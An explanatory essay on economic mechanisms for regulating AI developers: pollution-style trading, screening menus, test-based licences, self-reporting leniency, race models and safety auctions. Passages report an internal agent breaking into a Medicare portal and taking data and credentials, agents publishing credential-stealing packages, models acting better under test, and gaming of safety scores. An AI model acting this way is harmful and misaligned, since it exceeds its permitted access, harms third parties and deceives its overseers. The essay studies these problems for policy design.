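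Montero's solution is to let the bids determine how many licences the regulator sells, and to return part of the money. In the example, a single firm would buy 5 licences for 25 and get 12.5 back. Its net payment of 12.5 equals the total harm from its pollution, so the firm has the same reason to cut pollution as society does. With several firms, each pays for the harm it does to the public and to the other bidders. In an illustration in the 2006 draft, the refund falls to 10 per cent for three firms and 2.6 per cent for ten.

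Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in this auction, and the scheme still works if firms collude. Its budget does not balance, but the regulator ends up with a surplus. The regulator must also measure each firm's pollution accurately.

### Which AI duties could developers trade?

A duty is suitable for trading if the public doesn't care which developer performs it. Suppose developers A and B each owe 10 sets of questions for a common test suite, and each set costs 1 for A to write and 3 for B. If each writes its own share, the total cost is 40. If A writes all 20 and B pays A 2 for each of the extra 10, the total cost falls to 20 and each developer is 10 better off. Contributions to shared research, or to a pool of expert testers, could work the same way.

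Each developer still has to repair flaws in its own model, because if A makes its model twice as hard to misuse, a criminal can use B's instead. The developer that runs a model also has to protect it from theft, watch how it behaves and report its incidents, although it can hire others to help.

In theory, a regulator could sell allowances for the risk itself, so that a developer with a more dangerous model would need more of them. But no instrument measures a model's risk the way a sensor in a chimney measures sulphur dioxide. A developer whose model did well on a test could buy only a few allowances and still impose a much larger risk on the public than they cover.

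Computing power is easier to measure, and recent AI proposals focus on it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly limit on the computing used to run models for consumers, with tradable allowances. The limit is meant to improve efficiency, widen access and reduce energy use. It excludes training because a general cap would hurt research, so a developer could train a more dangerous model without any allowances.

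A proposal by Larsen and colleagues comes closer to a safety rule. As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it, countries would cap their total production of robots and AI computing hardware, auction tradable permits and pay the revenue to citizens. This would control how fast the industry grows, but a company could still use its permitted hardware carelessly. (Whether a cap is better than a tax depends partly on how uncertain the harm is.)

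Pollution policy also suggests how to divide duties that can't be traded. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* explains that a firm claiming high clean-up costs must accept a low level of activity, because otherwise every firm would claim high costs. An AI regulator could likewise offer lighter testing duties only to developers that accept tighter limits on how widely they release their models.

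### How developers fund shared work now

One joint fund already exists, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has raised more than $10 million since October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum as an industry body, contributed alongside several philanthropic donors. The fund pays independent researchers to study safeguards and evaluations. It received more than 100 proposals for its December 2025 grants, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

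The fund is about as large as one year's budget for the American government's AI testing centre. Theory predicts that voluntary contributions will be too small, and these are small compared with the companies' revenue. That doesn't prove the prediction, because the companies also fund their own safety research and publish some of it. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum also announced an agreement to share information, and it has since reported on exchanges about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing a warning costs much less than doing research, but it is hard to catch a company that withholds one.

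One proposal for changing how developers contribute is a provision-point rule, under which pledges take effect only if they reach a target by a deadline. *Resourced Authority* (2026) applies this rule to the oversight of AI agents. If two developers each value a project at 4 and each pledge 3 towards its cost of 6, both gain 1. But each would prefer to pledge 2 and have the other pledge 4, and if both pledge only 2, the project fails. Some versions pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the target isn't met, which makes holding back less attractive.

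*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government top up developers' contributions to safety research, using revenue from a public insurance scheme that developers pay into. A formula called quadratic funding sets the total each project receives. It adds the square roots of all the contributions to a project and squares the result, so a project receives more when the same sum comes from several contributors than from one. If two developers give 1.5 each, the project receives 6, and the government pays 3 of it. If one developer gives 3 alone, the project receives 3, and the government adds nothing.

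The formula requires the government to know who the contributors really are. Otherwise, a single developer could split 1.5 equally among four front organisations and also get 6 for its favourite project, with the government paying the other 4.5.

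## How can a regulator tell safe developers from unsafe ones?

A regulator with few inspectors would like to watch the riskiest developers closely and leave the others mostly alone. It can't rely on asking developers how risky their models are, because they would all claim to be safe. Economists usually address this problem with a menu, in which the regulator writes two or more sets of rules, lets each developer choose one, and learns something about the developer's risk from that choice.

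Under Baron and Myerson's 1982 rule for monopolies, the regulator in effect offers a menu of price and subsidy combinations. A firm with low costs picks one with a low price because it profits from selling more. Laffont and Tirole's 1986 model also leads to a menu. Suppose a regulator wants a developer to run a safety programme and offers either a fixed payment of 10 or full reimbursement. A developer that can run the programme for 8 takes the fixed payment and keeps 2, while one that can't run it for less than 12 asks for reimbursement.

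### A menu that sorts developers by risk

Suppose a developer's chance of causing a serious incident next year is either 1% or 10%, and only the developer knows which. The regulator offers two tracks. Track A has light duties that cost the developer 2, plus a penalty of 100 if an incident occurs. Track B has close supervision, which costs a flat 6, and no penalty. The developer's average costs are:

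| Chance of an incident | Track A, penalty of 100 | Track A, penalty of 30 | Track B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 10% | 12 | 5 | 6 |

With a penalty of 100, the safe developer picks track A and the risky one picks track B. The regulator can then send its inspectors to the risky developer, and the safe one saves 3 compared with a rule that closely supervises everyone. Both tracks cost 6 at a risk of 4%, so developers below that risk pick track A and those above it pick track B.

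But if a developer can pay at most 30, both developers pick track A and the regulator learns nothing. With this menu, the penalty must be more than 40 to separate them.

The regulator could respond by making track A's duties heavier. If the duties cost 3.5 instead of 2, track A would cost the safe developer 3.8 and the risky one 6.5, so the two would again choose different tracks. But the margin for error would be smaller, because track A costs the risky developer only 2.7 more than the safe one with a penalty of 30, compared with 9 more with a penalty of 100. If the regulator misjudges the cost of the duties by 1 or 2, both developers may end up on the same track.

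The menu also affects how careful developers are. A developer saves 1 for each percentage point of risk it removes on track A, but nothing on track B. Suppose the risky developer could cut its risk from 10% to 1% by spending 2 on safeguards. It would then pay 5 in total on track A, so it would add the safeguards and switch from track B. If the safeguards cost 4, the total would be 7, and it would stay on track B with its risk still at 10%. Supervision on track B therefore has to reduce the risk directly.

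### Fryer's proposal for AI

Roland Fryer applied this idea to AI in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article. He argues that current rules can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in hiring if the outcomes are discriminatory, and he says that some companies he works with, fearing lawsuits, have dropped hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than people did alone. The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the theory, since a firm that has a good algorithm but no easy way to prove it's good may do better to stop using it.

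*WSJ Opinion*, a short summary of the article, illustrates the proposed menu with two tracks. On one, a company gets lighter duties if it gives a certified auditor full access. On the other, it can keep its secrets but faces strict liability, meaning it pays for any harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. A risky company is expected to avoid the auditor and choose liability.

Whether safe and risky developers choose different tracks when offered an open, audited track or liability depends on how accurate the audit is. Suppose an incident causes harm of 100, and the developer is liable for all of it. Liability then costs 1 on average for a safe developer with a 1% risk of an incident, and 10 for a risky developer with a 10% risk. On the open track, giving the auditor access costs 0.5, and failing the audit brings a penalty of 15. If the auditor fails 80% of risky developers and 2% of safe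 ones, the open track costs a risky developer 12.5 on average and a safe one 0.8, so the risky developer chooses liability and the safe one chooses the audit. But if the auditor fails 5% of safe developers, the open track costs them 1.25 on average, and they choose liability too.

Limits on what developers can pay can prevent the regulator from telling them apart. If neither developer can pay more than 30 after an incident, liability costs the safe one only 0.3 on average and the risky one 3. Both choose liability over an audit and keep their secrets, so the regulator learns less than it would by simply requiring an audit. The proposal also needs honest auditors, who may be hard to find if the developer pays them.

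*WSJ Opinion* is sympathetic to Fryer but argues that the tracks are harder to design because companies differ in how careful they are as well as in how risky they are. It also objects that some companies don't know their own risk.

Current rules seem to reveal some information about developers, contrary to the summary's claim that they produce only paperwork. Developers in Europe can sign the Code of Practice or defend their own method, and developers in California write their own safety promises. The main weakness of these choices is that signing a code is about as burdensome for a risky developer as for a safe one. A menu of options separates the two only if the burden of choosing an option depends on how risky the developer is.

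### Developers that don't know their own risk

Suppose a developer believes its risk is 2% when it is 10%. From the first menu it picks track A, expecting to pay 4, but it will pay 12 on average. The regulator then supervises a risky developer lightly because the developer was overconfident. Two developers with identical models may also choose different tracks because one has more optimistic staff.

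Uncertainty is less of a problem when the developer admits it. Suppose a start-up thinks its risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Track A would cost it 7.5 on average, so it chooses track B and pays 6. If it investigated first, it would pay 3 on track A if the risk were 1% and 6 on track B if the risk were 10%. That averages 4.5, so it would be willing to spend up to 1.5 to find out. The firms Figueroa and colleagues studied often preferred not to know how harmful their products were, and a well-designed menu can reverse that preference. Capping the penalty at 30 removes this benefit too, because the start-up would then choose track A whatever it found.

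In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that the regulator can't see developers' beliefs. They find that Pigouvian taxes don't lead to the best outcome when developers and regulators disagree about the risks. They propose a two-stage alternative. The regulator first decides whether a model can go straight to the public or must start in a sandbox, a limited release under supervision. If the model starts in the sandbox, the regulator uses what it learns there to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This approach relies more on the model's behavior than on the developer's beliefs.

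### Tying earnings to test results

A regulator can also use a model's test results to get unsafe providers to stay out of the market. Singh and colleagues study a rule in which a provider pays a fee to enter the market, and its test results then set a limit on its earnings there. A provider that doesn't expect to earn back the fee stays out.

Suppose a licence costs 15 and lets a provider earn 250 if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If a bad model has a 6% chance of passing by luck, its provider expects to earn 15, which only covers the fee, so it gains nothing by entering. A provider whose model has a 50% chance of passing expects to earn 125, so it enters. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule, because each provider has to risk its own money on its model passing.

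Singh and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one if and only if the set of test-result distributions that break the requirement is closed and convex. A model's distribution is how likely it is to produce each possible test result. Convex means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so if every score below 85 fails, a score of exactly 85 must fail as well.

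The condition about mixtures is easy to break. Suppose a regulator sets two tests, each with a pass mark of 85. One model scores 80 on the first test and 100 on the second, and another scores 100 and 80, so each fails one test. A provider that owns both can send each question to one of them at random, with equal probability. The combined service then averages 90 on both tests and passes, though the provider has improved neither model. It also passes if the first model gets any share of the questions between one-quarter and three-quarters.

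No schedule of fees and earnings can solve this problem. A provider that alternates between two models earns the average of what each would earn alone, so if neither model can be expected to earn more than the fee, the mixture can't either. A rule that keeps out both models therefore keeps out the mixture, even though the mixture meets the requirement. The rule also keeps out a single model that scores 90 on both tests, because the regulator sees the same results from that model as from the mixture.

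A mixture of models that scores 90 may be less safe than another service with the same score, even if the two are equally good for some purposes. Suppose the tests measure how often a model refuses to help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. An attacker can repeat a question until it reaches a model that answers it, so on each subject the service protects the public only as well as the model that is weaker on that subject.

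A regulator may be able to enforce each requirement in a list perfectly on its own but not the whole list, because a model that breaks any one requirement is non-compliant. Regulators are likely to meet this problem, since safety rules often contain a list of requirements. Singh and colleagues point out that a requirement about the group for which a model performs worst has the same weakness.

### What the remedy costs

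The regulator can close the loophole by treating every mixture of failing models as a failure. In the example, a service would pass only if its two scores added up to more than 185. The two original models and all their mixtures each total 180, so they fail. But a model that scores 90 on both tests also fails, even though it beats each pass mark by five points. The regulator therefore keeps out every unsafe provider but also turns away some safe ones.

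Another remedy is to set a pass mark for the average of the two scores. Nobody can then turn two failing models into a passing service by mixing them. But with a pass mark of 85, the model that scored 80 and 100 passes on its own because its average is 90, so the regulator has given up its original requirement.

The regulator might prefer to ban mixing models, or to test each one separately. Both are difficult if it sees only a service's answers, since it can't tell how many models produced them. Some commercial services already choose a model for each request, often for good reasons. Testers who can inspect the developer's systems could check how the service chooses, which is another reason to give testers access to more than the finished product.

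Singh and colleagues tried their approach in three experiments. In the first, a simulated regulator prohibited three patterns of test results, and a provider mixed all three in equal parts. When the regulator compared the mixture with each prohibited pattern separately, it gave the provider a licence. The provider did not participate when the regulator also prohibited mixtures.

The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model can do well by recognising the background instead of the bird. Singh and colleagues compared a model trained in the ordinary way with a second model trained to do well on its hardest group of pictures. After the regulator used 300 pictures to set its baseline, the second model's permitted earnings rose to the maximum of 250. The ordinary model's provider couldn't recover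 its fee of 15. The difference came mainly from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

In the third experiment, providers bet on the fairness of their own models. Each provider chose how much to stake, and its permitted earnings rose with each good result and fell with each bad one. The regulator allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between the rates at which a model gave two groups a positive prediction. Providers with a gap of 0.45 entered, but some with a gap of 0.5 might stay out even though they met the limit. The test compared individual pairs of predictions, which exaggerates the gap. At the rates in the experiment, a true gap of 0.5 would appear as 0.58, just under the limit.

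These experiments use simulations and a small image classifier, and none tests a danger like loss of control. The theorem also assumes that providers know how their models will perform and enter only if they expect a profit. If models behave better in tests than in ordinary use, even a perfect rule about test results will admit unsafe ones.

### Why more companies can mean less information

Officials often have no menu or licence scheme and just ask companies whether a new technology is safe. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows how they can learn less from ten companies than from one.

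In the model, a regulator has to approve or prohibit a technology that could benefit or harm society. The incumbent already sells a product in the market, and other companies want to enter with the new technology. The companies know how good each version of the technology would be, but the regulator doesn't. If the regulator approves it, the company with the best version takes the whole market.

The newcomers currently earn nothing, so any of them that expects to win will ask for approval, even if its product would be worse for society than the existing one. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from its request. The incumbent has something to lose, so it recommends the technology only if it would win the new market with a better product than it sells now. The regulator can therefore believe its recommendation. But the incumbent also won't recommend good technology that would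 let another firm win.

Suppose each company's version has an even chance of being better than the existing product, and the regulator approves only on the incumbent's advice:

| Number of companies | Chance that the best version beats the existing product | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

More competition improves the technology but makes the incumbent less likely to win, and so less likely to recommend it. A regulator that follows the incumbent's advice may look captured by the industry, though in the model it is making the best use of its information.

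With enough companies, the regulator may become optimistic enough to approve the technology by default. It then prohibits the technology only if no newcomer asks for approval, which means that the incumbent would win and still prefers the old market. If the technology is worse than the existing product and there are five companies, the regulator finds out only one time in five.

Callander and Li suggest giving the incumbent a temporary monopoly in the new market. Suppose it earns 5 a year now and could earn 10 a year from the new technology until a better rival displaced it, and it values each year's income 10% less than the previous year's. It would recommend approval only if it were protected for at least seven years, which is a long time to keep better products out of a market that changes as fast as AI.

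Letting the incumbent buy the best newcomer works better in the model, because the incumbent then profits from recommending the best product. However, the newcomer can't win approval alone, so it sells for nothing, which would leave it no reason to develop the product. Callander and Li also suggest opening the existing market to newcomers and having the regulator listen to whichever company wins there.

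The result depends on the companies being unable to prove their claims. The regulator in this model also can't pay or fine them, or commit to a rule in advance, as Baron and Myerson's regulator can. AI developers can provide test results that outsiders can reproduce, so an official may be able to believe a newcomer too. Callander and Li also exclude an outcome in which all the companies tell the truth and the regulator ignores any single one that contradicts the rest, arguing that companies with nothing to gain wouldn't take part.

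### Rewarding developers that report themselves

A developer often learns about an incident before the regulator does, and sometimes nobody else would ever find it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how a regulator can encourage violators to report themselves without weakening deterrence.

Suppose the penalty is 100 and the regulator catches one violation in twenty. A violator that stays silent pays 5 on average. If the regulator charges violators who report themselves slightly less than 5, they will report, and breaking the rule will still cost almost as much as before. The regulator saves the expense of investigating them and can start to limit the damage earlier. They would stay silent if it charged them the full 100, and would have little reason to avoid violations if it charged them nothing.

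An incident in Australia shows what happens when developers can decide for themselves whether to report. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, give these dates:

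- 19 June: the agent broke into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of old training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws.
- 11 September: the agency's staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
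- 15 September: the agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office learned of the incident.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the break-in and knew about it for at least the last 29. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was far too slow, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia*.

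Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The account OpenAI gave after waiting was still unreliable. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, and officials repeated this to their minister. OpenAI later said that the agent had retrieved some credentials, in a statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces in part. A short first warning, followed by corrections, would have let the agency close the flaw weeks earlier.

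OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents is currently voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters. Kwon also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI eventually reported it without a legal duty to, so fear of fines isn't the only reason developers come forward. But OpenAI's disclosure led to public anger and a parliamentary inquiry.

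Lower fines for developers that report incidents may not outweigh the bad publicity. Suppose publicity costs a developer 20 whenever an incident becomes known, and outsiders discover one hidden incident in twenty. A developer that reports loses 20 even if the regulator forgives it completely, while one that stays silent expects to lose only 1. The regulator would have to penalize concealment by more than 380 to make reporting worthwhile. If outsiders discovered half of all hidden incidents, a penalty slightly above 20 would be enough. Leniency therefore works best when the regulator or the victims have a good chance of discovering incidents on their own.

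### Australia's plan and the limits of a reporting duty

In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator will be able to penalise companies that don't quickly report cybersecurity incidents to the government, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model causes. It wants to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

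Companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though the government hasn't settled how quickly they must report. The scheme would then resemble Kaplow and Shavell's, in which those who report face a lower penalty than those who hide. But if a developer's report can be used as evidence in a trial for the new crime, and the protection covers only civil fines, its lawyers may advise it to stay silent or report as little as possible.

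European law gives less protection to developers who report incidents. Under the Code of Practice, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the developer can still be fined. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research group LawAI, suggests a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation, where people who report safety problems are protected from sanctions. It also proposes a milder version, in which the Commission would presume that developers who report all their incidents are acting in good faith.

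Developers in Europe can also argue that they don't have to report. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack may fall outside it. The Commission's guidelines do include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

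OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it didn't report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare break-in. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain these differences.

LawAI wants California to base incident reporting on events that others can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, instead of on tests that depend on a developer's judgment. Developers would have to report these events even if they did no harm. This would make it harder to argue that an incident doesn't count, but the state would receive many more reports. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

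A wider duty to report would put the greatest burden on developers that look for incidents, as the current deadlines do. LawAI points out that SB 53's confidential summaries have a similar weakness, because a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal models less thoroughly. Searching is also expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old data for similar incidents, and each one it found could bring more bad publicity.

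LawAI therefore recommends that California also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. In the Medicare case, even a rule requiring OpenAI to report the incident as soon as it discovered it would have left up to 54 days during which the company didn't know what its agent had done. An inspector could check whether a developer keeps records of its agents' actions and how soon it reviews them.

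## What changes when developers are racing each other?

Competition discourages developers from researching harms and telling officials what they know, and it can also make safety work a competitive disadvantage. When developers are racing to be first, a rule's incentives have to outweigh the value of winning as well as the cost of the safety work.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

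A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the level of enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind. It therefore stays behind only if the leader's safety is no more than Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the highest safety level that keeps the leader ahead is 0.3, and at that level the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

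The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and so does a wider range of capability, because skimping on safety then gives less of an advantage. Having fewer teams usually helps too. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capability, because they all settle on the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts its safety sharply.

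Armstrong and colleagues warn that racing developers may take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, which would be an argument against making developers publish what their models can do. But in their model the highest score always wins, so a small cut in safety can decide the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume instead that a larger lead improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), they found that revealing capabilities reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues' warning therefore seems to apply to a special case, though some people at AI companies may believe they are in it.

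*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason why the number of rivals matters. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can all help in some circumstances.

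### Which races need a penalty?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) argues that some races are better left unregulated. In its model, two developers must complete a number of steps to win a prize. A careful developer pays a small cost at each step and moves at speed 1. A developer that cuts corners pays nothing and moves faster, but if it wins, it may lose everything in a disaster.

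Let the prize be 100 and the faster speed 1.5, and ignore the small sums that change hands along the way. The table shows what a developer earns on average, adjusted for how long the race takes:

| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Careful against a corner-cutter | Corner-cutter against a careful rival | Both cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 75 | 37.5 |
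| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

When the risk is 20%, both developers are better off cutting corners. At 50%, each still gains by cutting corners whatever the other does, but they end up with 37.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both were careful. At 90%, a developer with a careful rival is better off being careful too. If developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more, as Han and colleagues assume, private and joint interests conflict at this speed when the risk is between about 33% and about 78%. A regulator needs to step in only within that range.

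In the model, punishment slows down the developer who receives it. Punishing everyone who cuts corners can go wrong in two ways. If the punishment is effective and easy to impose, it also deters risks that would have benefited both developers, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. If it is weak and hard to impose, too much corner-cutting remains when the risk is in the middle range. The regulator could punish only in that range, but it would have to know the risk beforehand, and with a new technology it usually doesn't.

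Han and colleagues propose instead that developers choose whether to pledge to be careful. If both developers in a race pledge, either can be punished for cutting corners, but a developer that refuses can cut corners freely. The pledge works because, in much of the middle range of risk, a strategy spreads of being careful with rivals that have pledged and cutting corners against those that haven't, so refusing to pledge no longer lets a developer take advantage of a careful rival. Developers decline the pledge and race when the risk is low, and are careful without a pledge when it is high. The regulator never has to estimate the risk, but somebody has to punish broken pledges effectively, or some developers will pledge and cut corners anyway.

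The case against blanket penalties has a serious weakness, because a disaster in this model harms only the developer that caused it. At a risk of 20%, racing earns the two developers 20 more in total than being careful. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, the average harm would be more than 20, and the "over-regulation" would be worth having. Voluntary pledges suit risks that developers mostly bear themselves, but the freedom to decline a pledge is a serious defect when the risks fall on everyone else.

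Subsidies are another way to avoid over-regulation. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* summarises earlier work by the same group, which found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can suppress too much innovation.

All of this is theory, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and language models play a similar race. An unsafe move gains 1.5 steps instead of 1, and the players can't see the finishing point. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase *Frontier LLMs Show Extreme Policies*. If models do play more extreme strategies than people, simulations with them are a poor guide to what executives would do.

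### How large must the fine be?

Two developers are competing for a prize of 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one cuts corners on safety, its chance rises to 70% and it saves 5, so its expected gain is 20 + 5 = 25.

It gains just as much if its rival has already cut corners, since its chance rises from 30% back to 50%. So both cut corners and the odds return to 50–50. The only changes are that each developer saves 5 and both models are more dangerous.

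With 20% detection, the fine must be 25/0.2 = 125 to deter the developer from cutting corners. If the law caps fines at 60, detection must reach 25/60, or about 42%. Without the race, cutting corners would save the developer only 5, so a fine of 25 would be enough at 20% detection. The race makes the necessary fine five times as large.

Real caps on fines are far lower than this. If the prize were worth $10 billion, a developer would gain $2.5 billion by cutting corners. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, which wouldn't be enough to deter it even if detection were certain.

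Taking away the prize would be a stronger deterrent. If a developer caught cutting corners must withdraw its model and lose all 100, cutting corners stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches about 36%. But the regulator has to act before the winner has collected most of the money, and it must be willing to force the withdrawal of a model that customers already rely on.

The prize for coming first may also be smaller than developers believe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that AI development may have no finishing line. If coming second were worth 40, cutting corners would gain a developer only 17, and the fine needed to deter it at a 20% chance of detection would fall from 125 to 85. Rules that help rivals catch up could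 therefore reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but they could also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

Inspectors make mistakes as well. If they also wrongly fine 5% of careful developers, being careful no longer avoids the fine altogether, and what deters is the difference between the two rates:

| Corner-cutters fined | Careful developers fined | Fine needed | Average loss to a careful developer |
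|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 125 | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 167 | 8 |
| 20% | 15% | 500 | 75 |
| 60% | 15% | 56 | 8 |

In the third row, a careful developer expects to pay 75 in fines and gain only 50 from the prize, so it won't take part. A larger fine can't solve that, because it drives away careful developers too. Better inspections help with both problems, as the last row shows.

### A prize for the safer model

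Instead of raising the penalty for being unsafe, a regulator could pay developers to compete on safety. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a contest that works like this:

1. The regulator sets a pass mark for safety, a deadline, a release date and a premium such as a tax credit.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on making its model safe, and submits it. A firm can't get this money back.
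3. The regulator rejects models below the pass mark and clears the rest for release.
4. It pairs the cleared models at random and gives the premium to the safer one in each pair.

Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers have also spent their bids. With a pass mark alone, every firm spends exactly what it takes to pass. The premium gives it a reason to spend more. If passing costs *p* and the premium is worth *v* to a firm, the firm's best bid is

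*b* = *p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*

where *F*(*v*) is the share of competing firms that value the premium at less than *v*. Firms that value it more bid more, so *F*(*v*) is also the firm's chance of winning its pairing.

If passing costs 0.5 and the premium is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 0.5 to a firm, a firm that values it at 0.3 wins 60% of the time. The second term is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the third is 0.09, and the bid is 0.59. The firm spends 0.09 more than passing requires and expects a premium of 0.18, for a net gain of 0.09. Bidding 0.75 would guarantee a win but reduce the net gain to 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. The average bid is about 0.58.

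The premium also brings in firms that would otherwise stay out. If releasing its model is worth 0.45 to this firm, it would have a net loss of 0.05 under a plain pass mark but a net gain of 0.04 with the premium.

In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, the auction increased participation by up to 15% and spending on compliance by up to 20%, compared with a pass mark alone. These figures are approximate because the simulations assume that every firm competes if its two rewards together exceed the cost of passing, although some of those firms would do better to stay out. The one experiment with real AI models tested only whether more safety costs more. In it, an image classifier became fairer between racial groups as the share of minority faces in its training data rose from 5% to 50%.

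The scheme depends on measuring safety with a single number. Bornstein and colleagues suggest weighting several measures into one score, but a developer can then win the premium by doing well on measures that are cheap to improve while neglecting an expensive one like loss of control. If a firm can train its model to score well on the tests without making it safer, the contest gives it a stronger incentive to do so than a pass mark does.

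Somebody must also pay for the premium, which has to be large enough to matter to the developer. A $10,000 tax credit, one of the paper's examples, wouldn't interest a frontier lab. Faster approval, another of its suggestions, costs the treasury little and could be worth a great deal in a race, but it would make the regulator rush its review of the models that win.

The common release date may be the most useful part of the design when developers are racing. A developer that finishes a month early gains nothing and may as well spend the month on safety. But one that misses the deadline has to wait for the next auction, so developers would probably start rushing again as each deadline approached. The regulator would also need the power to approve models before release, which none of the current rules provides.

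### Can rivals slow down together?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

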